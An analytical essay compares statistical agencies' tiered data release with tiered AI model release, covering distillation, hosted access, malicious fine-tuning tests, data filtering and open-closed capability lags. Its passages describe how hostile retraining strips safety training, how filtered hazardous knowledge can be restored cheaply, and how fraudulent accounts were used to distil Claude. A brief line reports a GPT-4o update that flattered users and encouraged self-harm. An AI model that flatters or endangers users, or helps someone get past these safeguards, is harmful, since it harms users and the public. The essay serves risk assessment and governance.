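| Synthetic file | Open weights of a model distilled from the stronger one | Download, run and modify the distilled model |
| Validation server | Hosted service | Send requests to the strong model and receive its answers |
| Licensed file | Restricted weights on application | Run the strong model on their own computers under an agreement |
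| Enclave | Supervised access to restricted weights | Study the strong model on the developer's system and take out reviewed results |

### How closely the tiers match

Google's models illustrate the first row. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, which it says it built from the same research and technology as Gemini, its most capable family. It offers Gemini only as a service. An agency makes a public-use file by reducing the confidential one, so its staff know what they took out. Google, however, trains each Gemma model separately and can learn what the model can do only by testing it.

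A distilled open model resembles a synthetic file because both pass on patterns from something confidential without releasing it. An agency producing a synthetic file fits a model to its records and publishes samples from that model. A developer distilling a model also draws samples from a model it keeps confidential, but then fits a new model to those samples and publishes the new model.

Staff can check a synthetic file more thoroughly than a distilled model before release. An agency can compare every synthetic row with the confidential file and delete any that match a real person too closely. A distilled model can generate endlessly varied answers, so its developer can test only some of them. A fixed collection of the strong model's answers would be closer to a synthetic file, because a reviewer could read all of it before publication.

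A hosted service works like a validation server. The user sends a request, the strong model runs on the developer's computers, and the user receives only the answer. The developer can screen requests and answers, keep a record of them and close accounts. A company could build its software with the open model and send only the hardest requests to the service. It could also check how far to trust the open model, as a verification server does for synthetic data in statistics, by sending the same requests to both models. If their answers agree on 340 of 400 requests, the agreement rate is 85 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

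In an AI enclave, an approved researcher could examine the model's internal calculations or retrain it, but could not copy the weights. Staff could enforce this partly by limiting how much data researchers can take out. A model with 800 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, while a researcher's tables and charts might take up a few megabytes.

Google DeepMind sets looser conditions than an enclave for access to the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. The company opened a free web server in May 2024 and published the code that November, but academics have to apply for the weights. Successful applicants can download them and work on their own computers, like the researchers who held licences from the National Center for Education Statistics. They may use the weights only for non-commercial work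 and may not pass them on.

### Tiers that differ only in safeguards

Some products that look like a weaker and a stronger model are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are an example. A statistical agency does something similar when it gives two groups of users the same confidential file under different rules.

This arrangement can work while the developer hosts the model, but it leaves the developer without a weaker model to release. If Anthropic released Fable's weights, it would also be releasing Mythos's, and anyone running them could leave out the hosted version's filters.

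The same problem affects some of the safeguards on any hosted model. Meta attributes the refusals of Muse Spark, a model it launched in April 2026, to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails in the surrounding system. The guardrails are not part of the weights, so a developer that releases the weights of such a model has to test it without the guardrails.

### Proposals for graded access

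Researchers proposed tiers like these before most of these models existed. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued that developers should let people use a model, usually through the cloud, without handing it over. The developer would have to restrict what users could do and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying the model.

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sets out six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. Her list makes finer distinctions than "open" and "closed", but it ranks only how a developer releases a system. It doesn't include a threshold for how dangerous a model must be before it belongs on a more restricted level. Statistics Canada's score is meant to help make that decision for data.

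In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager start from what outside researchers need. They propose research interfaces that would give approved users more control over a model, and more information about it, than ordinary customers get. Of these proposals, theirs most resembles a research data centre.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, argue that these levels don't show who can use a model in practice. They add three considerations: the hardware and money a model requires, the technical skill needed to use it, and how well it suits the user's purpose. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Running it locally took at least eight specialised chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more, so many researchers could not use the weights even though they were free to download.

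A developer shouldn't treat that cost as a lasting safeguard. In October 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* announced an open model that runs on two Apple desktop computers, though it has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the Llama model.

Solaiman and colleagues review earlier work on AI release and governance, but not on official statistics. The statistical literature could add practical detail to their framework, such as how to check what leaves an enclave and how to track what successive releases reveal together.

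### Four ways to make the open model weaker

The open model should lose much more dangerous ability than useful ability. To measure both, a developer can give the strong model and the open one the same tests, some on ordinary work and others on hazardous tasks. If guessing alone would score c, the share of ability that the open model retains is

(open score − c) / (strong score − c)

On a test with four options per question, guessing gives an expected score of 25 per cent. If the strong model scores 85 per cent and the open one 55, the open model retains (55 − 25)/(85 − 25), or half, of the strong model's margin over guessing. The developer wants this share to be high on ordinary work and low on hazardous tasks.

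The tests also need enough questions. If two models each answer a different set of 740 questions and get about 60 per cent right, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is still 5 percentage points. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows it.

A model with fewer parameters, trained in the same way, generally retains fewer rare facts and does worse on long or difficult tasks. It loses some ability in every subject, not only the dangerous ones. A developer can measure the loss by training the same design at several sizes on the same data and testing each model.

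Parameter count predicts capability much less reliably when the models come from different years. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), from a company that benchmarks AI models, gives Meta's 30-billion-parameter open model a score of 35 on a general index. Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter open model that Meta released 16 months earlier, scores 14. A rule that let developers publish only models below 50 billion parameters would have allowed the more capable model and blocked the other.

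Shrinking a model's file weakens the model little. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the documentation for a compressed version of the model, reports that storing each parameter in about four bits lowered average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 1 per cent or less.

**Distillation from the stronger model.** In the simplest version, the developer collects prompts, has the strong model answer them, discards the bad answers and trains a smaller model to reproduce the rest. A richer version also uses the probabilities that the strong model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a sentence begins "The vet treated the", and the strong model gives "sheep" a probability of 70 per cent, "goat" 20 and "horse" 10. One sampled answer contains only one of these words, while the probabilities show how likely all three are. Training then adjusts the smaller model to minimise

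−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the strong model's probability for word i and qᵢ is the smaller model's. The sum is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Google used the strong model's probabilities in this way to train Gemma 3, which it released in 2025.

The smaller model learns the subjects covered by the prompts best, just as a synthetic file preserves the relationships that the agency modelled. A developer could therefore leave out prompts about weapons. But the smaller model may still learn relevant chemistry from harmless prompts, so the developer should compare it with the strong model on excluded subjects as well as included ones.

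Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark to carry out tasks on a user's own computer. As of August 2026, Glimmer scored 35 on the index, and Muse Spark 1.2, a closed model, scored 57. The 22-point gap combines the effects of distillation and smaller size. To separate them, Meta would need to train another model of Glimmer's size without Muse Spark's outputs.

A developer can use software to find hazardous documents and delete them before training. Users then lose the model's help with those subjects, and often with related ones because no filter is perfectly accurate. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million scientific documents are hazardous, and the filter catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It deletes 9,500 hazardous documents, misses 500, and deletes 99,900 harmless ones, so about 91 per cent of what it removes is harmless.

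In 2024, EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds protein models, published the weights of ESM3-open, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and offered larger versions, with up to 98 billion, only through a service. It also removed data on viruses and some toxins before training the open version, which made the model less useful for legitimate work on viruses.

Comparing ESM3-open with the largest version of ESM3 can't isolate the effect of data filtering, because the two models also differ in size. To measure that effect, a developer needs two models of the same size, one trained on the full data and one on the filtered data. The developer then has to test whether the filtered model lacks the hazardous knowledge, because *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) reports that such knowledge can persist after filtering or return with modest retraining.

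A developer can also keep its newest model closed and publish the one before it. Users lose whatever the newer model does better, and the developer can measure that loss by running the same tests on both.

Delayed release of model weights has a precedent in census records, which the US National Archives opens after 72 years, when most of the adults in them have died. But an old model can still do everything it could when new, so waiting helps only if defences improve in the meantime, for instance because companies have fixed the software flaws the model can find. The developer should also repeat the hazard tests with current tools before release, since the original results may understate what someone could now do with the model.

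Meta appears to have used this method for Muse Spark Open. Lambert infers that the open model is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026). Meta had already released version 1.3 on 2 September, without saying whether it would open the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Three days before the open release, Meta announced two closed models that it claimed could rival the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude (News, *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition*, 2026).

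Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Yet Muse Spark Open is not much weaker than Muse Spark 1.2, the model it probably came from. Lambert estimates that the extra safety training lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. Most of the protection must therefore come from the safety training or from limits that Muse Spark 1.2 already had.

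### Testing the open model as an attacker would

OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025. Before release, it tested how dangerous someone else could make them. A statistical agency does much the same when its staff try to identify respondents in their own public-use file by matching it to the best outside data they can find.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. The team, all at OpenAI, trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating a threat, let it browse the web, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice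 system to find a hidden piece of text.

They then tested whether the altered model reached "High", the capability level at which OpenAI's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. It did not, and it performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below that level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests on the larger model and also concluded that it did not reach High in either subject.

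OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is the strongest kind of pre-release evidence among the cases here, because the team had OpenAI's own training tools and expertise, which few attackers could have matched in 2025. But it covers only two subjects, and later attackers will have better tools. OpenAI can't withdraw downloaded copies if a new method makes them more dangerous.

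A rule that compares each release with existing open models also needs a limit on the total increase over time. Suppose developers consider a release acceptable if it scores no more than 2 points above the best open model on a biology test. Ten such releases could raise the best open score by 20 points. Developers could prevent this by also setting a fixed maximum score.

### Meta's evidence for Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

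Meta used a less demanding assessment for Muse Glimmer. Glimmer fell outside the company's definition of frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, but Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence". Meta rated the risk as moderate or lower in chemistry and biology, in cybersecurity, and from loss of control.

Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests on Glimmer. Meta inferred the other two from Muse Spark 1.0, a stronger model that had received the same rating. This reasoning is sound only if Muse Spark 1.0 was tested without the hosted service's guardrails, since users can run Glimmer without any. Meta also doesn't mention retraining Glimmer to make it more dangerous, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

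The table shows results, in per cent, for three of the six chemistry and biology benchmarks that Meta reported. Kimi K3 is a much larger open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Benchmark | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 86.5 | 85.9 | 89.1 |
| Solving practical problems in virology | 37.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
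| Questions on laboratory protocols | 80.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 |

Meta concluded that Glimmer was roughly as capable as other models of its size and less capable than larger open ones, so it was unlikely to make new threats possible. Kimi K3 scored higher on all six benchmarks, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the test. On the four-option questions about hazardous biology, Glimmer's margin over guessing is about 96 per cent of Kimi K3's. Both models score near the top of the scale, where a test can hardly distinguish a safe reduction in capability from no reduction. The virology problems separate the models more clearly, and a developer deciding between tiers should give more weight to harder tests like these.

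Google took a similar approach with Gemma 3. It said in March 2025 that because the model had improved at science, it had specifically tested whether the model could help someone make harmful substances, and that the results indicated a low risk.

Muse Spark Open is a harder case because it is much closer to Meta's best models. Its safety depends on protections that still work when users run the model themselves. Meta says it gave the model additional safety training for this reason, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's policy. The company published a model card on the day of release but said the full evaluation report would follow.

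Statistical agencies normally finish their disclosure review before publication, but outsiders could not judge the full evidence for Muse Spark Open until its weights were in circulation. They most need the result of retraining the model to remove its safety behaviour, including how much skill and computing power that took.

Meta also attached conditions to the weights, as some agencies do with public-use files. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy, and companies whose revenue exceeds $20 million a month need a separate licence to deploy the model. Lambert expects that many users will ignore the licence and that Meta will pursue only egregious violations. The conditions may help Meta against a large company but offer little protection against an anonymous attacker.

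According to The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in August that independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. That is a weaker check than review by the Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, which examines the files themselves. The same article cites two unnamed sources saying the US government would not include open-weight models in its voluntary safety tests.

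## Where the comparison between data and models holds and fails

When statistical agencies and AI developers publish a reduced version of something they want to protect, both have to predict what a skilled outsider will do with it, and neither can recall it. Most of the weaknesses in the comparison arise because an agency protects facts about people, while a developer tries to keep dangerous abilities out of reach, and outsiders can often rebuild an ability from other sources.

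### Release is permanent

A developer can repair a hosted model after launch. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the open model that OpenAI released four months later. When they wrote, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to retrieve the copies. An agency that publishes a flawed public-use file cannot retrieve the copies either.

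*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a developer should take extra precautions at a lower level of dangerous ability if it plans to publish a model's weights than if it keeps them private. The advice is notable because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes the weights of its own GLM models. Statistical agencies follow the same logic when they leave a margin of safety in a public file but not in an enclave.

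Withdrawing a release can still reduce its use. If an agency removes a file from its website, casual users may not look for another copy. The effect could be greater for a very large model, because few people own the hardware to run it and most rely on a company to host it. Withdrawal would not stop a well-funded attacker, who would have kept a copy.

### Releases combine

An intruder can combine a public-use file with every earlier table from the same survey, and attackers can similarly combine methods and models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested several safeguards meant to keep hazardous biology out of language models. Some resisted one kind of attack and some another, but none withstood both kinds used together. A developer who tests each kind of attack separately can therefore approve an unsafe model, just as a reviewer can approve three tables that look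 harmless individually but together reveal everyone's age.

Modified copies of a model also accumulate. Tse and colleagues point out that one person who removes a model's safeguards can share the modified copy with many others, so the developer has to plan for the most skilled person likely to alter the model. A statistical agency can add up the ε values of its differentially private releases and stop releasing data when the total reaches a set maximum, but model developers have no equivalent number to add up.

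### Testing as an attacker would

In both fields, people need to test protections by trying to defeat them. The Census Bureau did this when it attacked its own 2010 tables, and OpenAI did it when it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

These tests are easier for agencies because agencies hold the correct answers. The Bureau could count how many reconstructed records matched real ones. A developer can count a model's correct answers to virology questions, but has no list of the attacks the model would make possible. Researchers also haven't agreed how to measure an attacker's effort. Casper and colleagues list training steps, amount of text, computing power and human work as competing measures.

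### No fixed limit on what an open model can do

No later computation can weaken the guarantee of differential privacy. A developer can't offer a similar guarantee for an open model, because further training, better tools and more computing power can all make the model more capable.

More computing power alone can make a model much more capable. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes Lyptus Research's tests of GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed OpenAI model. When the testers let the model process two million tokens (words or parts of words), it could handle hacking tasks that would take a person about 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, the same model could handle tasks that would take 10.5 hours. The developer of a hosted model can limit such use, but users of an open model are limited only by the hardware they can afford.

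Tools can also replace missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without hazardous biology could still answer questions about it when given a passage containing the answer. They note that someone who can search for the passage could also read it, so the model may help little. It might help more if the task involved combining hundreds of passages, but Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had compared models with and without this knowledge on realistic research of this kind.

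Ordinary public-use files have no formal guarantee either, and agencies publish them without knowing what data or computing power future intruders will have. An agency that accepts this uncertainty for a public-use file can't consistently refuse to publish a model only because the model carries the same uncertainty.

But in practice, information removed from a public-use file is harder to restore than information removed from a model. If the file shows the veterinarian's income only as "$250,000 or more", no computation can recover the exact figure of $312,400 from that row. An intruder would have to find it somewhere else, and few other people have it. By contrast, if a developer removes a subject from a model, anyone who has textbooks or data on that subject may be able to put it back.

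### How long built-in protection lasts

The most common protection is to train a finished model to refuse harmful requests or to suppress what it knows about a subject. This is easy to apply but doesn't last. Casper and colleagues report that, in independent tests, the best methods survived only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the safeguards in recent open models hardly interfered with its hacking tests.

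Removing the knowledge before training works better. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on hazardous biology. They checked every document against a list of warning terms. About 8 per cent contained at least two of the terms. The team either deleted all of these documents or, in part of the training data, let a second program decide which to keep. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

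On the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than guessing about hazardous biology, and the team saw no loss in unrelated subjects. The protection held up through 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training withstood. It also survived harmless retraining on encyclopaedia articles, which quickly undid a method that scrambles a model's internal response to hazardous topics. Without that resistance, a company could remove the protection by accident when adapting an open model to its own documents.

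O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the protection would take less than $100 of computing. The larger obstacle is finding suitable data. The dataset O'Brien's team used, together with similar datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to create. The team expects that collecting good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. Nobody has measured how well an attack would work with a cheaper, poorer dataset.

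Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, ran a similar experiment on protein models. These models learn from known protein sequences and can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of some of the training data. The filtered models did worse on tasks involving viruses. But retraining them on the missing data restored almost all of their performance, and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model.

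By a standard rule of thumb, training a model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. For the largest protein model, which saw 315 billion tokens, this gives

6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ calculations

Restoring the filtered model's performance on viral sequences took between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10¹⁹, or less than half a per cent as many. Someone who starts from the filtered weights therefore avoids more than 99 per cent of the work of building an unfiltered model, because those weights already provide general skill with proteins.

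Restoration took three to six times as much computing at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, so larger models are harder to restore. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, the upper estimate for a model with 98 billion parameters would still be only about $2,600. Filtering is worth doing because it stops accidental and unskilled misuse, but a developer shouldn't treat it as permanent. It protects best when the removed data are hard to obtain.

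### Separating use from harm

Tiered data release works because researchers and intruders usually want different things. An economist may need the average pay of veterinarians, while an intruder wants to know what one particular veterinarian earns. An agency can alter individual records and still keep the average fairly accurate, at least for large groups. A developer could release a model's useful abilities and withhold its dangerous ones if the two were as easy to separate.

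In some areas of biology, filtering the training data can weaken a model's hazardous capabilities while leaving related ones almost intact. As Maiwald and colleagues increased the size of their models, the unfiltered ones improved at predicting mutations in both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models made 99 per cent of the same improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36 per cent on viral ones, though the 95 per cent confidence interval for the viral figure runs from 13 to 60 per cent. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none, so a developer has to check each hazard that the filter should cover.

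Filtering seems to work where a dangerous ability depends on specialised knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering is more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can delete, while a tendency such as writing abusive text doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Even for knowledge, results vary with the details. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's team found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

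Harmful and useful knowledge are much harder to separate in computer security. A programmer who repairs a security flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it. In an October 2026 test listed in *Open-weight models*, by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for about $1,000 each. Removing a model's ability to understand such fixes would also remove much of its usefulness to programmers. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for filtering.

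Use and harm can overlap in statistics too, as in the study of rural veterinary shortages. Agencies keep the detailed records for such work in an enclave, and researchers have proposed similar arrangements for AI:

- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a hosted model in two versions, one filtered for the public and one with its full abilities for trusted users.
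- Maiwald and colleagues mention a training method that confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer can remove that part from the public version and keep it for approved users, so a single round of training produces both tiers.
- O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a filtered hosted model a restricted reference library. The filtered model can use what it reads there, which is a weakness in an open model but useful here.

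These proposals would help vaccine researchers, who lose most from a filter on viruses. A developer that published the weights of the public version would still need to test how easily someone could restore the missing part.

### What users can take from a hosted model

A hosted model shares a weakness with a validation server, since a user can reconstruct part of the protected material from enough precise answers. Agencies reduce this risk by reviewing results and limiting requests.

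A developer can't limit a hosted model's output nearly as strictly as a statistical agency limits the output of a validation server. An economist may need only a few coefficients from the server, but customers pay for a hosted model because it produces a lot of text, and each answer could be used to train another model.

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using its Claude models in this way without permission in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed to them more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

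| Developer | Exchanges attributed to it | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, using tools, coding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using tools |

The 24,000 accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily produce, so a limit on each account would do little unless it also restricted honest customers. At 100 exchanges per account, the companies would have needed about 165,000 accounts. That would be harder to arrange, but Anthropic says a single reseller of access had already run more than 20,000 accounts at once. The Census Bureau avoids this problem because its staff approve a named researcher and a specific project before validating anything.

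Anthropic says it looks for coordinated patterns across accounts, shares warning signs with other companies and has tightened identity checks. It is also developing ways to make answers less useful for training rival models without making them worse for customers. This resembles adding noise to statistics and may involve a similar compromise, because an explanation that helps a student can be just as useful for training a rival model.

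The evidence comes from the records of Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter and supports limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic says it identified each developer with high confidence, but its statement doesn't measure how much the rival models improved. The figures are good evidence that large-scale copying is feasible, but weak evidence of how much ability it transfers. Anthropic also argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so if Anthropic is right about the source of the exchanges, some abilities may have passed from a restricted tier to an open one without Anthropic's consent.

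Distillation is a legitimate method, as Anthropic acknowledges, but a developer who uses it to make an open tier has to assume that rivals may use it on the restricted tier.

### Rivals who publish their own weights

An agency can restrict its microdata effectively because nobody else has the same records. Commercial databases may contain the veterinarian's age and address, but not the full answers she gave in confidence. If the agency closes its public file, those answers become harder to get and usually stay that way.

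A developer can protect its own weights, but it can't stop another company from building and publishing a similar model. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and said it would release the weights within ten days. In Moonshot's own tests, the model generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but below Claude Fable 5.

Rivals can have good commercial reasons to publish their weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within three days because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, explains that open weights let other companies run the model on their own hardware, which spreads it further than Moonshot could alone. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions. Publishing weights becomes more attractive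 to a Chinese developer as US export controls further limit its supply of chips.

A developer's decision to withhold a model works more like a delay than a pledge of confidentiality. Its value depends on how soon an equally capable open model appears.

### How long a withheld ability stays scarce

Epoch AI estimates that in the first five months of 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It measures models on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap on the index was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 7 to 11.

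The measured lag between open and closed models depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model released five months earlier, scored 153.5, but the uncertainty in both scores is larger than the difference. Epoch's main method counts such models as level unless the closed one is clearly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months.

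Other measurements give similar or longer lags.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

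AISI tested models on 70 short security tasks and several simulated networks. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI tested, performed about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured open models as 6 to 10 months behind closed ones, so the lag had narrowed on its tests.

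These figures help show what a developer gains by waiting. Suppose a developer launches a hosted model and publishes its weights d months later, while rivals publish an equally capable open model L months after the launch. Publishing the weights makes the ability openly available L − d months sooner than it would otherwise have been, or no sooner if d is larger than L.

| Developer's wait before publishing | Months gained by open users if rivals take 4 months | Months gained if rivals take 7 months |
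|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 |
| 3 months | 1 | 4 |
| 6 months | 0 | 1 |

The same calculation limits what a developer can achieve by withholding weights forever. If the lag is four months, open models gain the ability four months after launch, however long the developer keeps its own weights closed. If the developer also tests the model privately for two months before launch, defenders who have access from the start get six months to prepare. In that time a software company might repair many of the flaws in its software, but a health system could hardly build new vaccine factories.

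The true period may be longer. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of both kinds of test, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the period would be nearly eight months.

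An average also doesn't predict when open models will match a sudden advance. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from two closed models, and cautions that its results don't show when open models will match them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June, although GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, the best closed model was still 9 points ahead on the index used.

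Few people can run the largest models themselves, so releasing a model's weights doesn't immediately give everyone its abilities. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. A withheld ability may therefore reach well-equipped users within months and hobbyists somewhat later.

The lag depends partly on what developers do. It could shorten if rivals distil more from hosted models, or if leading companies publish stronger weights for others to build on. A developer may correctly calculate that its own release brings an ability forward by only a month, but if several developers act on the same calculation, the lag they are relying on will shrink.

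### A measure of risk for models

Match risk and ε help an agency decide whether a release is safe enough. For models, the easiest substitute to calculate is the difference in benchmark scores between the open and closed versions, but the table shows how far it falls short of ε.

| Measure | What it describes | Covers untried attacks | Adds up across releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match risk | Chance of identifying a record | No | No |
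| ε | Limit on what one person's record can reveal | Yes | Yes |
| Benchmark gap | Ability that the open model lacks on certain tests | No | No |
| Restoration cost | Price of regaining an ability that the developer removed | No | No |
| Uplift | How much more people can do with the model than without it | No | No |

A benchmark gap is closer to match risk, since both depend on assumptions about the attacker. But match risk estimates an event that the agency wants to prevent. A score of 48 per cent on virology questions doesn't mean that an open model gives anyone a 48 per cent chance of causing harm. The gap also changes with the choice of tests. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, explains that an index from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, can show larger differences than Epoch's because it uses different benchmarks. On Epoch's index, the lag has stayed between about three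 and seven months since early 2025. Both indices test models in simple set-ups, without the software that programmers normally use to run them.

A developer can make the gap more informative by testing the open model at its strongest, with hostile retraining, good tools and a large computing budget. The developer should also report the cost of restoring any ability it removed, including the cost of collecting the data. Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of up to $79 covers only computing, and an attacker who had to collect the data might spend much more.

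Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open weights. They propose judging the likelihood and severity of harm from the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it, the settings in which they would use it, and how well society could cope. Statistics Canada similarly combines the chance of disclosure with the harm it would do. With either method, two careful assessors may choose different ratings.

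Uplift would be the most direct evidence. Suppose 100 volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task with existing tools, and 100 others also use the new model. If 10 of the first group succeed and 16 of the second, the estimated uplift is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. That result would be consistent with both no effect and a more than doubled success rate. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 960 people in each group. The developer would need to complete the trial before publishing the weights, and someone would have to repeat it as better tools appeared.
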